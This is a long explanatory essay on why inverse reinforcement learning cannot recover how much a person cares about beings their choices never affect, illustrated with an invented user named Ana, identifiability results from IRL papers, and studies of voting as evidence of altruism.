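# Learning how much an agent cares about beings it cannot affect

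## What value learning is, and why it misses concern for people out of reach

Value learning is the task of inferring an agent's goals or preferences from data about it, so that an AI can act on them. The agent is usually a person, and the data are usually records of what the person did, such as which road she took or which job she turned down. But people also care about strangers on other continents, wild animals and the dead, and a few care about civilisations that may exist elsewhere in the universe. People's actions hardly affect these beings, so records of those actions contain hardly any evidence of how much people care about them.

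Value learning exists because most goals are hard to write down. A reward function scores states or outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Chess has a simple one: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has an equally short one for scrambling an egg. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the IRL problem to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell and points out that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that remains. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good.

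IRL still works at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how a team used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The team's model had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The method could find these trade-offs because travellers face them every day.

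### An errand for a neighbour

Suppose that an assistant on Ana's phone plans her evenings and uses IRL to learn what she wants. (Ana and her numbers are invented.) Some evenings, on her way home from work, she takes a ten-minute detour to carry shopping up the stairs for a neighbour with a bad knee. On a dry evening, the detour lowers her own welfare by 2 units and raises the neighbour's by 10, and she makes it. On a wet evening, it would lower her welfare by 6 units, and she goes straight home.

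A reward function can explain the dry evenings if it counts the neighbour's welfare as well as Ana's comfort, but not if it counts her comfort alone. The assistant can estimate her altruism weight α, which is how much one unit of another being's welfare counts for Ana relative to one unit of her own. The dry evenings imply that 10α is at least 2, and the wet ones that it is at most 6, so α lies between 0.2 and 0.6. A few evenings of drizzle, when the detour lowers Ana's comfort by 4, would narrow the range.

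Other people, and animals, can go into the same sum:

U = own welfare + Σ αⱼ × (welfare of being j)

Here U is what Ana tries to maximize, and each being j has its own weight. Values of this form are additive, meaning that each being's welfare adds to the total regardless of how the others fare. The essay *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* applies this model to a few sample people. A completely selfish agent gives everyone else a weight of 0, and a completely altruistic one gives everyone a weight of 1. A mother between these extremes gives her partner and each of her children ½ and everyone outside the family one ten-thousandth, which is just enough for her to sacrifice herself to save ten thousand strangers. The essay assumes that no weight is negative, so it leaves out spite.

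Ana's sum has a term for each resident of a town on the far side of the world. Her weight for them might be 0, 0.1, or 1. The assistant can't tell which, because the shopping doesn't affect the town.

### People one will never meet

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made the general form of this argument in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), under the heading "People I Will Never Meet". He assumes that the value learner is studying an unrealistically convenient agent, one that reasons perfectly from its evidence, has a causal model of the world, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

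The agent's utility depends on the state of the whole world, including people it has never thought about. It can choose well without computing that utility in full, because comparing its options requires only the things that differ between them. In a later review of the post, Wentworth gives the example of a utility that is a sum of terms, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) and so on, and a decision that affects only X₃. The other terms are the same for every option, so they cancel when one option's total is subtracted from another's, whatever their size. Programmers call the underlying technique lazy evaluation, which lets a program describe an infinite list and compute only the entries that some other step requires.

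Wentworth gives the example of a random person in Mumbai. He values that person's happiness but never needs to think about it, because noise swamps any effect his actions have there. Ignoring it is efficient for him, but it leaves an observer no way to learn from his choices how much he cares. A choice depends only on the outcomes it could change, so an observer can learn from it only how much the agent values those outcomes.

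The agent here makes no mistakes, so this problem is separate from the familiar one that people are irrational and say one thing while doing another. More data of the same sort would not help either. A thousand more evenings would give a very precise estimate of Ana's weight for her neighbour, but no better an estimate of her weight for the town. Economists who estimate preferences from choices face a version of the same limit. Rawat and Rust state formally that how often someone picks each option determines only the differences in value between the options.

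The cancellation depends on additive values. Suppose Ana minded inequality, and wanted to help her neighbour more when the neighbour was badly off compared with the rest of the world. Then news from the distant town could change what she did on a dry evening, and an observer might detect the effect.

An agent's choices also depend on the effects it expects, so value learning can't infer anything from effects the agent cannot foresee. If Ana doesn't know that her brand of coffee ruins a grower's water supply, buying it shows nothing about how much she values the grower's welfare.

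### What readers replied

A commenter on Wentworth's post thought the conclusion was too quick and sketched a procedure for estimating how much a person cares about each being. The procedure is to list everything the person could have done over some past period, and how each act would have affected every person, plant, animal or ghost they might care about, and then compare that list with what they actually did. The gap between the actual effect on each being and the greatest possible effect, suitably scaled, gives the weight the person places on that being. For example, giving $100 to a clean-water charity in Africa would imply more concern for that cause than for AIDS or for Pakistan. The strength of that concern would depend on whether the donor took ten hours to earn the $100 or received it in 17 minutes as income from a fortune.

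A second reader objected that this reads too much into a gift. Most people who give to a water charity never considered the alternatives, so their gift does not reflect a preference for water over AIDS. The reader cited the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*, which argues that people act under a description. A man who kisses his girlfriend may also be kissing the tallest woman in the room, and a stranger watching him once cannot tell which of the two he meant to do. The reply was that more observation would solve this, since someone who saw every kiss could work it out. That seems right in this example, but it assumes that the two descriptions will eventually pick out different women, as they do when a taller woman is in the room with his girlfriend. No comparable situation ever distinguishes an Ana who cares about the distant town from an Ana who does not.

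Wentworth made three points in reply to the procedure. First, he may care about people he cannot significantly affect, such as prisoners in North Korea. Second, he argued that a choice gives too little information. If he could give one dollar to any of n people and gave it to person 3, an observer would learn that he preferred person 3 to all the others, but not how he ranked the rest. Picking one of ten people conveys at most about 3.3 bits, while a full ranking of the ten takes about 22, and a set of weights takes more than a ranking. Third, the procedure has to cover every being the person thinks matters, and that category exists in the person's own model of the world. An AI would need to find out what the category corresponds to in the real world before it could start.

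A lifetime of varied choices would help make up for how little information each choice gives, but the prisoners are supposed to be a case that no number of choices would settle.

The first reader had a good answer about the prisoners, though. A person's power to help them is tiny but not zero, and one can see how much of it the person uses by checking whether they vote for and lobby politicians who might do something, spend any time looking for a way to help, or do anything that makes matters worse. Someone who looks for a way to help and finds none has still given evidence of wanting to help. Wentworth's example is therefore weaker than his argument, because North Korean prisoners are very hard to affect, while the argument in its strict form needs beings whom the agent expects not to affect at all. On the question of who counts, the reader conceded that it belonged to philosophy and took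 the answer as given.

Another commenter said that the analysis fails for anyone who cares about people separated from them in time. This is correct for people in the past but not for future people, because much of what anyone does today will affect them.

One reader responded more bluntly, denying that the concern is real. The reader argued that billions of people are very poor, while the readers of such posts are mostly rich and give away sums they barely notice. On this view, people value an image of themselves as caring, and a clever AI would discover this and help them maintain that image. The objection has some force when strangers are within reach, because declining to help them is a choice and therefore evidence of how much people care. The strength of that evidence depends on what helping would have required and achieved. When nobody can help, no one has made such a choice, so the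 lack of help is not evidence that people don't care.

### Four ways to be out of reach

An agent's reach is the set of outcomes its available actions can appreciably change. Beings can fall outside this reach for different reasons, and the reason affects what an observer can learn.

Some beings are practically out of reach. They are causally connected to the agent, but its actions change them too little to notice or predict, as with Wentworth's person in Mumbai. Kaj Sotala illustrated this with a pile of money in a comment on TurnTrout's *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), a post about how to judge the size of an AI's effects. If the money is fifty steps away, it doesn't matter whether those steps lead left or right, because it is within reach either way. If the money is on the moon, moving it to Alpha Centauri wouldn't change the would-be spender's plans, because both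 places are simply "unreachable" to them, though the two would not be equivalent for someone with a rocket.

Others can be reached only through collective action. An individual can't free a prison camp, but a government might, and individuals have a small say in what governments do. A calculation in *A gentle primer on caring* shows how misleading private conduct can be as evidence of how much someone cares in these cases. In its example, a country has ten million rich citizens, there are ten million poor people outside it, and each citizen is 100 times as wealthy as each poor person. If welfare grows with the logarithm of wealth, $100 adds about 100 times as much to a poor person's welfare as its loss takes from a rich person's. A citizen who values everyone else's welfare at α times their own will make a private gift only if α is above one in a hundred. A law that takes $100 from every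 citizen and gives it to the poor still takes only $100 from that citizen, but ten million people gain, so the law is worth backing if α is above roughly one in a billion.

A citizen whose weight is one in a hundred thousand will therefore keep her own $100 and favour the law, without being inconsistent or hypocritical. An observer with only her bank statements could infer that her weight is below one in a hundred, but would be wrong to round that down to zero, as the blunt reader more or less did. The model is simple, and the essay mentions that taxes have costs and governments waste money, but only extraordinary waste would close a gap of seven orders of magnitude.

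Other beings are causally out of reach, meaning that nothing the agent does can affect them. They include the dead and anyone living too far away for light from Earth ever to reach them. Voting and lobbying cannot improve their lives, and the first reader's answer about the prisoners does not apply to them.

Beings that the agent wrongly believes in pose the opposite problem. Somebody who leaves food out for a ghost expects the ghost to benefit, so the food is good evidence of concern, but the ghost doesn't exist. In a comment on the same TurnTrout post, Wentworth pointed out that an AI trying to preserve such a person's ability to get what they want has no good target. If it uses the person's own estimate of how happy the ghosts are, then tricking them into thinking the ghosts are content counts as success. If it aims at the ghosts' actual happiness, it cannot succeed because there are no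 ghosts.

### Why an AI would need the missing weight

The weight Ana gives the town's residents can matter in practice even if she can never affect the town herself. It would make no practical difference if she were the only one acting, but value learning is meant to hand what it finds to an AI, whose reach may be much wider than hers.

Suppose the assistant now also buys goods for a million users and can trace the effects of its orders through a long chain of suppliers. One contract would raise Ana's welfare by 3 units and lower that of each of 1,000 people in the distant town by 0.1 units, or 100 units in total. If Ana's values give the townspeople a weight of 0, the contract scores +3, and if they give them a weight of 0.1, it scores 3 − 10, or −7. The score is zero at a weight of 0.03, and every evening the assistant has observed fits weights above and below that equally well.

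Rawat and Rust describe a related failure in IRL generally. Two reward functions can both explain all of an agent's observed behaviour but predict different behaviour in a new environment, where the same actions lead to different results. Giving an AI more power or better foresight than its user changes the environment in this way. Having the AI copy Ana instead of learning a reward function doesn't help either, because she never faced a decision about the contract, so there is no behaviour to copy.

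The danger is greatest for beings who are practically out of reach or reachable only through collective action, since an AI could plausibly come to affect both, whereas it could do no more for the dead than Ana can. The learner is also likely to err toward indifference. If it were built to prefer the simplest reward function that fits its data, it would leave the townspeople out, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero, and nothing Ana did on her way home would correct the error.

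## Checking which concerns a person's choices can reveal

An observer can work out which concerns a person's choices could reveal before watching the person choose anything. The observer needs only a description of what the person can do and where each action leads. For each being, the observer checks whether any available action would change how well that being can expect to fare. If none would, no record of the person's choices contains information about how much the person cares about that being, even if the person sometimes chooses carelessly.

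### The decision problem

IRL usually describes a person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of actions and a set of states, which are the ways the world might be at a given moment. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function r(s, a) scores each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

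A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Many IRL methods assume that the reward is linear in features. A feature is a quantity such as Ana's earnings on a given evening or her neighbour's welfare, and the reward adds the features up, each with its own weight:

r(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …

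The sum that Ana maximizes has this form, with a weight of 1 on her own welfare and α on another being's. The learner starts with the features and looks for the weights. Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the value of a policy:

V(π) = w₁F₁(π) + w₂F₂(π) + …

Here F₁(π) is the expected discounted sum of feature 1 when Ana follows π, and so on for the other features.

### Why the weight drops out

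Suppose one of the features is a being's welfare, and its expected discounted sum is the same number, c, under every policy Ana could follow. Then every policy's value includes αc, so the term cancels when a perfect optimiser compares policies, as the unaffected terms did in Wentworth's example.

IRL usually allows for mistakes by assuming that people choose better actions more often. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices approach optimal ones.

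The weight drops out of this model too. In any state s that Ana can get into, the being's expected discounted welfare must be the same whatever she does next, since otherwise two policies that differed only from that point on would have different totals. Call this amount c(s), and write q(s, a) for the part of Q(s, a) that comes from everything else. Then

P(a | s) = exp(β[q(s, a) + αc(s)]) / Σ_b exp(β[q(s, b) + αc(s)])

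where the sum runs over all the actions b that she could take. The factor exp(βαc(s)) multiplies the top and every term of the bottom, so it cancels:

P(a | s) = exp(βq(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βq(s, b))

α no longer appears, so any record of Ana's choices is equally probable whatever her weight is. A Bayesian observer multiplies the prior probability of each weight by the probability of the record given that weight. Since the probability of the record is the same for every weight, the posterior on α equals the prior, however many evenings are observed.

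This assumes that the observer's prior treats α as independent of Ana's other weights. An observer who believes that people who help their neighbours tend to care about strangers will revise the estimate of α after seeing her carry the shopping. But that revision depends on the observer's belief that the two concerns are related, which would need its own evidence.

A learner that doesn't use Bayes' rule has the same problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, gives the formula that maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used method, uses to adjust its weights. The method compares how much of each feature appears in the observed behaviour with how much its current weights predict, and changes the weights to close the gap. For a being Ana can't affect, every set of weights predicts the same amount. Apart from chance, there is no gap to close, so that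 being's weight stays at the value the programmer first gave it.

In an invented example, Ana can work an hour's overtime, carry her neighbour's shopping, or go straight home. The overtime is worth 3 units to her. Carrying the shopping raises the neighbour's welfare by 10 units, which is worth 4 to Ana because her weight for the neighbour is 0.4. Going home is worth 0. With β = 1, the probability that she carries the shopping is 72 per cent, that she works overtime 27 per cent, and that she goes home 1 per cent.

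In a distant prison camp, the prisoners' welfare is −50 this evening and every evening after, which adds up to −500 with γ = 0.9. Ana's three options are worth −497, −496 and −500 if her weight for the prisoners is 1, and 3, 4 and 0 if it is 0. The percentages are the same in both cases.

The prisoners' welfare can change over time. A new commandant might improve it, or a hard winter might make it worse, and Ana might read about either in the newspaper. Such changes make c(s) differ between states but not between actions, so it still cancels as long as values are additive.

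### What a small influence reveals

Most people have some influence over most of their contemporaries, so it is worth asking how much a small influence helps the observer. Suppose that Ana can sign a letter that raises the prisoners' welfare by a small amount ε. Everything else about signing it, such as the time it takes, is worth x to her, and x may be negative. Signing is then worth x + αε more than not signing, and the Boltzmann-rational model gives the probability that she signs:

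p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x + αε)))

Raising α by one unit raises β(x + αε) by βε, so if ε is tiny, p barely moves. Statisticians measure how much one observation can tell them about an unknown number by its Fisher information, which in this case is β²ε²p(1 − p). The information from n independent choices is n times as large, and the standard error of a good estimate is roughly one over its square root:

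standard error of α ≈ 1 / (βε√(np(1 − p)))

With β = 1, ε = 0.01 and p = ½, the standard error is 200/√n, so getting it down to 1 takes 40,000 choices, or one a day for about 110 years. Even then, the estimate can hardly distinguish someone who is indifferent to the prisoners from someone who counts their welfare as much as her own. A standard error of 0.1 would take four million choices. If the letter raised the prisoners' welfare by a full unit, about four choices would be enough for a standard error of 1. The information from each choice is proportional to the square of the person's influence, so someone with a tenth of the influence has to make a hundred times as many choices to reveal as much.

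A perfect optimiser's choices would reveal her weight more easily, but only at near-ties. She signs whenever x + αε is above zero, so a weight of 1 rather than 0 changes her decision only when x lies between −0.01 and 0. If x were equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, this would happen one time in 200.

Both calculations make the estimate of α look more reliable than it is, because they assume that the observer knows x. Suppose the observer underestimates x by 0.01, perhaps because Ana slightly enjoys signing things. To explain how often she signs, the observer has to attribute an extra 0.01 to the effect on the prisoners. Since ε is 0.01, this raises the estimate of α by 1. In general, an error of δ in x shifts the estimate by δ/ε, and more data does not reduce this shift. When ε is this small, the estimate is unreliable unless the observer measures x separately.

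If every letter has the same ε, the observer can't separate x from α, because only the sum x + αε affects what Ana does.

### What else behaviour leaves open

The weight a person gives to the prisoners is one of several things that their behaviour does not reveal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates a theorem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. A policy is optimal for a reward function exactly when there is no state in which departing from the policy for one step, then returning to it, would do better. Each possible departure rules out some reward functions, but a whole region always remains.

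Amin and Singh separate two causes of this. The first, representational unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions differ only in their units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so choosing between them is like choosing between dollars and cents. The second, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions differ in more than units but produce the same behaviour in the environment where the observer watches the agent. Ana's weight for the prisoners is an example, since weights of 0 and 1 would lead to different behaviour if she had the keys to the camp.

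For agents that choose with some randomness, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. Their agents maximize reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, which has a strength λ. If such an agent follows the policy π, its reward function must have the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′)

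and v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Counting shows why so much is left over. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and so n numbers remain free. Informally, the observer can't tell whether Ana likes being somewhere or likes what it leads to.

Changing the reward by choosing a different v is known as potential shaping, and adding a term for the prisoners' welfare is an example. The prisoners' expected discounted welfare, c(s), equals their present welfare plus γ times the expected value of c in the next state. Setting v(s) = αc(s) in the formula therefore adds α times their present welfare to the reward.

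*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model, so a better estimator would not remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of the result for much more general sets of states and actions, where the reward can also vary freely in situations the agent never enters. Researchers can get a unique answer by adding an assumption. Economists often set the reward of one reference action, such as staying at home, to zero in every state. But this makes an evening at home worth the same to Ana whether the prisoners are starving or free, which assumes that her weight for them is zero.

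How much a person's behaviour reveals also depends on how the person chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals how an agent ranks all policies in the environment where it was observed. Perfectly optimal behaviour generally reveals only which policies are best. Mistakes are informative when a person is Boltzmann-rational because the person makes serious ones less often than minor ones.

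These results assume that people discount the future exponentially, which they do not seem to do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone who divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. The rewards are −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for the benefit one step after that. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person joins. At the gym, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home. The paper proves that IRL generally can't recover even the correct optimal policy for agents like this. The prisoners' weight has no effect on choices under any such discounting rule, since an outcome that no action changes has the same discounted total for every action.

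### Watching more environments or more people

If one environment leaves v undetermined, a second can help. Cao and colleagues proved that two agents with the same reward function usually reveal it, up to a constant, if they have different discount factors or face sufficiently different transition rules. Suppose Ana takes an evening class, which she might do because she enjoys it or because she wants the qualification. Someone who shares her tastes but cares little about the future would keep attending only if they enjoyed the class.

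Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check by building a matrix from the transition rules and calculating its rank. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares in which an agent's moves sometimes went astray. After watching one agent in a world with a noise level of 0.4 and another in a world with a level of 0.2, they recovered the reward up to a constant.

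They also proved a negative result that covers the prisoners. If the state includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves on its own whatever the agent does, then no number of agents is enough to identify the reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each agent's environment. As before, the prisoners' term adds the same amount to every action within each environment, although each environment has its own version of c(s).

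Restricting the reward to a few known features can help identify it, but not in the prisoners' case. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance. They could not identify an unrestricted reward function, but when they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they recovered all three weights exactly. The firm's decisions affect all three quantities, including sales, which depend on productivity multiplied by a function of capital. A feature for productivity alone would have failed their test of identifiability, as would one for the prisoners' welfare, because the agent's decisions affect neither.

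We could get round the problem by observing a few agents who can influence the camp, if they had the same reward function as Ana. A guard who can share his food with the prisoners reveals a good deal about the weight he gives them, but we can't confirm from his behaviour that Ana gives them the same weight. Amin and Singh avoid this assumption by having one agent act in several environments that the experimenter chooses. If the experimenter can impose any transition rule, a small number of environments removes all the experimental unidentifiability. Such an experimenter could, for example, give Ana the keys so that her actions affect the prisoners. When the list of environments is fixed, their method picks a nearly optimal sequence to try. But if Ana's actions don't affect the prisoners in any of those environments, even the best sequence reveals nothing about the weight she gives them. Experimenters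 can add to the list by changing whom a choice affects, but only within limits.

A very weak connection passes the rank test but is of little practical use. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which an agent wants to be in one of two states. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it ends up. In the second, one action has a tiny effect, which is enough to pass the rank test. Yet a reward function with the opposite sign, which favours the wrong state, explains the behaviour almost as well. The paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the two environments are. The same difficulty arises with Ana's 40,000 letters, where the weight is identifiable in principle but nobody could collect the data.

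### From a person's choices to an AI's

The table below compares two reward functions. Both weight Ana's own money at 1 and her neighbour's welfare at 0.4, but the first weights the prisoners' welfare at 0 and the second at 0.5. The last two rows show options for an AI that could spend 5 units of Ana's money on a legal appeal that raises the prisoners' welfare from −50 to −10. All the numbers are invented, and each score covers a single evening.

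| Option | Own money | Neighbour's gain | Prisoners' welfare | Score if α = 0 | Score if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana works overtime | 3 | 0 | −50 | 3 | −22 |
| Ana carries the shopping | 0 | 10 | −50 | 4 | −21 |
| Ana goes home | 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 | −25 |
| AI does nothing | 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 | −25 |
| AI funds the appeal | −5 | 0 | −10 | −5 | −10 |

The two functions give the same differences in value between Ana's options. Both put the shopping 1 unit above overtime and 4 units above going home. For the AI's options, the first function puts doing nothing 5 units above the appeal, while the second puts the appeal 15 units above doing nothing.

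Rolland and colleagues show that a learned reward function is safe to use in a new environment exactly when watching the same kind of agent there would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The wind is exogenous, so they could never identify the reward, but after watching four agents in different winds they could train a new agent to act optimally in any other wind. The errors in the learned reward didn't matter because the new agent couldn't control the wind either. The AI in the table fails the condition, since watching Ana decide whether to fund the appeal would reveal something new about how much weight she gives the prisoners.

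Economists rely on this kind of transfer when they predict the effects of an untried policy. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market that estimates what buyers wanted while the tax on new cars was very high, then predicts what would happen under other taxes. According to the model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The new taxes would change the terms of a choice Danes already faced between cars and money, whereas Ana has never weighed anything against the prisoners' welfare. Rawat and Rust's survey, from August 2026, still lists the ambiguity of rewards among the basic problems that economics and machine learning share.

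In the worst case, transfer can fail completely. Skalse and Abate allowed the reward to depend on the state that an action leads to, and proved that two reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well can rank policies in nearly opposite orders under a new transition rule, however slightly it differs from the old one. One reason is that behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for a transition that never happens. If nothing Ana does ever frees the prisoners, a learner could give their release any score and still fit her behaviour. The result covers every conceivable reward function, so it is too pessimistic about cases like the Danish one, where economists have good grounds for ruling most of them out. Ana's behaviour gives the observer no such grounds in the case of the prisoners.

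The learner also needs to know what Ana thinks her actions do. Skalse and Abate found that the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to a wrong value of β, which rescales all the weights together, but not to a wrong transition rule. Suppose that ticking a box at an online checkout sends the prisoners a food parcel worth 1 unit of welfare. Ana thinks the box does nothing and ticks it half the time. After 400 purchases, an assistant that assumes she knows about the parcels will estimate her weight for the prisoners at 0, with a standard error of 0.1. This is worse than if there had been no box, because the assistant would then have kept its prior.

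## What votes show about concern for others

Each letter that Ana could sign for the prisoners would have a tiny but certain effect, whereas a vote will almost certainly change nothing but may change millions of lives if it decides an election. Votes can also influence matters that only governments can settle, so they are an obvious place to look for concern about people whom no individual can help alone. How much an observer can learn from Ana's vote depends on whether the observer knows how she voted or only that she did.

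### Turning out and choosing a side

Suppose a candidate promises a programme that would give $100 each to 10 million distant people and cost Ana $500 in tax. Going to the polls would take time and trouble that she values at $10. The pivotal probability, the chance that one vote decides the election, is 1 in 10 million. These numbers are invented. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that a dollar adds the same amount of welfare whoever gets it.

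Write p for the pivotal probability, B for the total benefit to others if the candidate wins, b for Ana's own benefit, and c for the cost of voting. If Ana cares only about the result, turning out to support the candidate is worthwhile when

p(αB + b) > c

Here B is $1 billion and b is −$500. Multiplying both sides by 10 million gives αB − $500 > $100 million, so α must be at least about 0.1. If Ana votes only out of altruism, she values a dollar for a distant stranger at least as much as ten cents of her own.

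Once she is in the booth, she has already spent the $10. Supporting the candidate is now better than opposing him when

p(αB + b) > 0

Since p is positive, it cancels, and the condition becomes α > 500/1,000,000,000, or 0.0000005. This is 200,000 times lower than the threshold for turning out. If the recipients are so poor that a dollar is worth 100 times as much to them as to Ana, both thresholds fall by a factor of 100, so the ratio between them stays the same.

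Ana's choice of candidate therefore shows that she cares, but she would have voted the same way with a weight of one in a million as with a weight of 1. The observer could tell a weight of 0.1 from a weight of 1 only if the programme cost Ana personally between $100 million and $1 billion. The observer would learn much more if she voted against the programme at its actual cost, because her weight would then have to be below 0.0000005, provided that she expected the programme to work and had no other objection to it.

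Turning out to vote is more informative about concern for others because a vote has a large expected effect. Ana pays $10 to vote, and her vote has a one in 10 million chance of giving strangers $1 billion. That chance is worth $100 to them on average.

### Does altruism bring people to the polls?

Self-interest cannot explain turnout in large elections. If Ana had a 1 in 10 million chance of casting the deciding vote and stood to gain $500 from a victory, her vote would be worth a two-hundredth of a cent to her. In 2007, Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued that concern for others could explain why people vote. Gelman (2009), in *"Rationality" does not imply "self-interested"*, compares a vote to a lottery ticket with those same odds, where the prize is a better national policy for hundreds of millions of people. The size of the country need not much affect this reason to vote,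 because doubling the electorate may halve the chance of casting the deciding vote but also doubles the number of people who gain from the result.

In *Go Vote!*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Brian (2008) agreed that rational voting takes some altruism, but thought that the model made "fairly heroic assumptions" and failed to explain why so many Americans should vote. He wanted a reason that held in all fifty states. This is a serious problem for the observer too, because presidential elections are decided state by state and some states are safe for one party. If the pivotal probability in a safe state were 1 in 10 billion, Ana would make the trip only if she valued a stranger's dollar at a hundred of her own (a weight of 100). Yet many people in safe states vote. Some go for the local races on the same ballot, but others must have a motive that does not depend on affecting any result,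 and people in close states may have it as well.

The threshold also depends on how likely Ana thinks she is to decide the election. If she believes the chance is 1 in 10,000, a weight of only 0.0001 is enough for her to vote. An observer who used the true probability would overestimate the minimum weight by a factor of 1,000.

Richard Jankowski, a political scientist, looked for a link between altruism and turnout in American survey data. According to Wikisum's *Jankowski*, an unsigned summary by graduate students, he argued that a sense of civic duty could not explain why turnout differs between national and local elections. He found that the only significant predictor of who voted was a measure of mild altruism, meaning a willingness to help unless it requires too much sacrifice. The summary refers to a 1994 presidential election, but none was held that year, so its details are unreliable.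 Even if the finding is right, something other than the good their votes might do may explain why kind people vote more often.

In *Attitude-Dependent Altruism, Turnout and Voting*, Rotemberg (2008) offers an altruistic explanation of voting that depends much less on the chance that one vote decides the election. He assumes that people care more about those who agree with them and feel better when they learn that others share their opinions. A vote then gives a little pleasure to everyone on the same side, whoever wins. For example, if an extra vote is worth a fiftieth of a cent to each of 10 million supporters, it is worth $2,000 in total. A person who gives fellow supporters' benefits 0.005 times the weight of their own would pay $10 to cast it.

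This accounts for votes that cannot affect the result. In Florida in 2000, 537 votes separated George Bush from Al Gore, while more than 97,000 people voted for Ralph Nader, who had no chance of becoming president. The model also predicts slightly higher turnout in close elections. To support the assumption about agreement, Rotemberg cites a study in which researchers left packets on the pavement in a mostly Jewish neighbourhood. Each held $2 for a medical charity, and some also held a completed opinion questionnaire. People forwarded the money more often when the answers favoured American aid to Israel.

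But if Rotemberg is right, turnout may be evidence of concern for people who agree with the voter rather than for the people a policy would help. Ana might vote for the aid programme to please its other supporters, most of whom live in her own country. Her vote would then show that she cares about them, but not how much she cares about the people who would receive the $100.

### When both motives favour the same party

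A vote is weak evidence of motive when the same choice is best for the voter and for everyone else. Mahler (2017), in *Do Altruistic Preferences Matter for Voting Outcomes?*, asked about 2,000 Danes which party they would vote for, which they would choose if they considered only themselves, and which if they considered only what was best for society. For 64 per cent, all three answers were the same, so they would vote the same way whether they were selfish or altruistic.

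The rest are more informative. Fifteen per cent would not vote for the party they thought best for society, and 29 per cent would not vote for the one they thought best for themselves. With the 64 per cent, these figures imply that about 21 per cent chose the party they thought best for society but not for themselves, 7 per cent did the reverse, and 8 per cent chose a party they thought best for neither. So when the two conflicted, about three times as many people chose the party they thought best for society as chose the one they thought best for themselves.

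Mahler cautions that although the votes of the 21 per cent rule out pure selfishness, some of these voters may have had another reason for choosing the same party. People may also want to look consistent or generous when answering a survey, but interviews with 12 people showed no sign of this, and changing the order of the questions made no significant difference. The votes are also limited as evidence for Ana's case, because a Dane who thinks about "society as a whole" may well be thinking of Denmark, and could put society first while giving foreigners no weight.

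### Putting a price on a result

One ballot gives only a very low bound on the weight a voter gives to others. An observer can learn more by comparing voters who face different costs from the same measure. If support falls from 70 per cent where the measure costs people $10 to 50 per cent where it costs them $30, and the voters are otherwise alike, then the median voter values the result at $30.

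Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, a Berkeley dissertation, traces this method to Deacon and Shapiro (1975). Later researchers applied it to an Oregon vote on open space, a Swiss vote on landscape preservation, and Washington State's votes on carbon pricing. Burkhardt and Chan (2017) applied it to several California ballot measures, and their estimates ranged from $3 a person for children's hospitals to $94 for transport.

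These sums mix concern for others with self-interest. A voter who would pay $94 for better transport may only want a quicker drive to work. To isolate concern for others, the observer must measure what the voter expects to gain personally. This is possible for eggs, because people also buy them in shops.

### Voting to ban the eggs one buys

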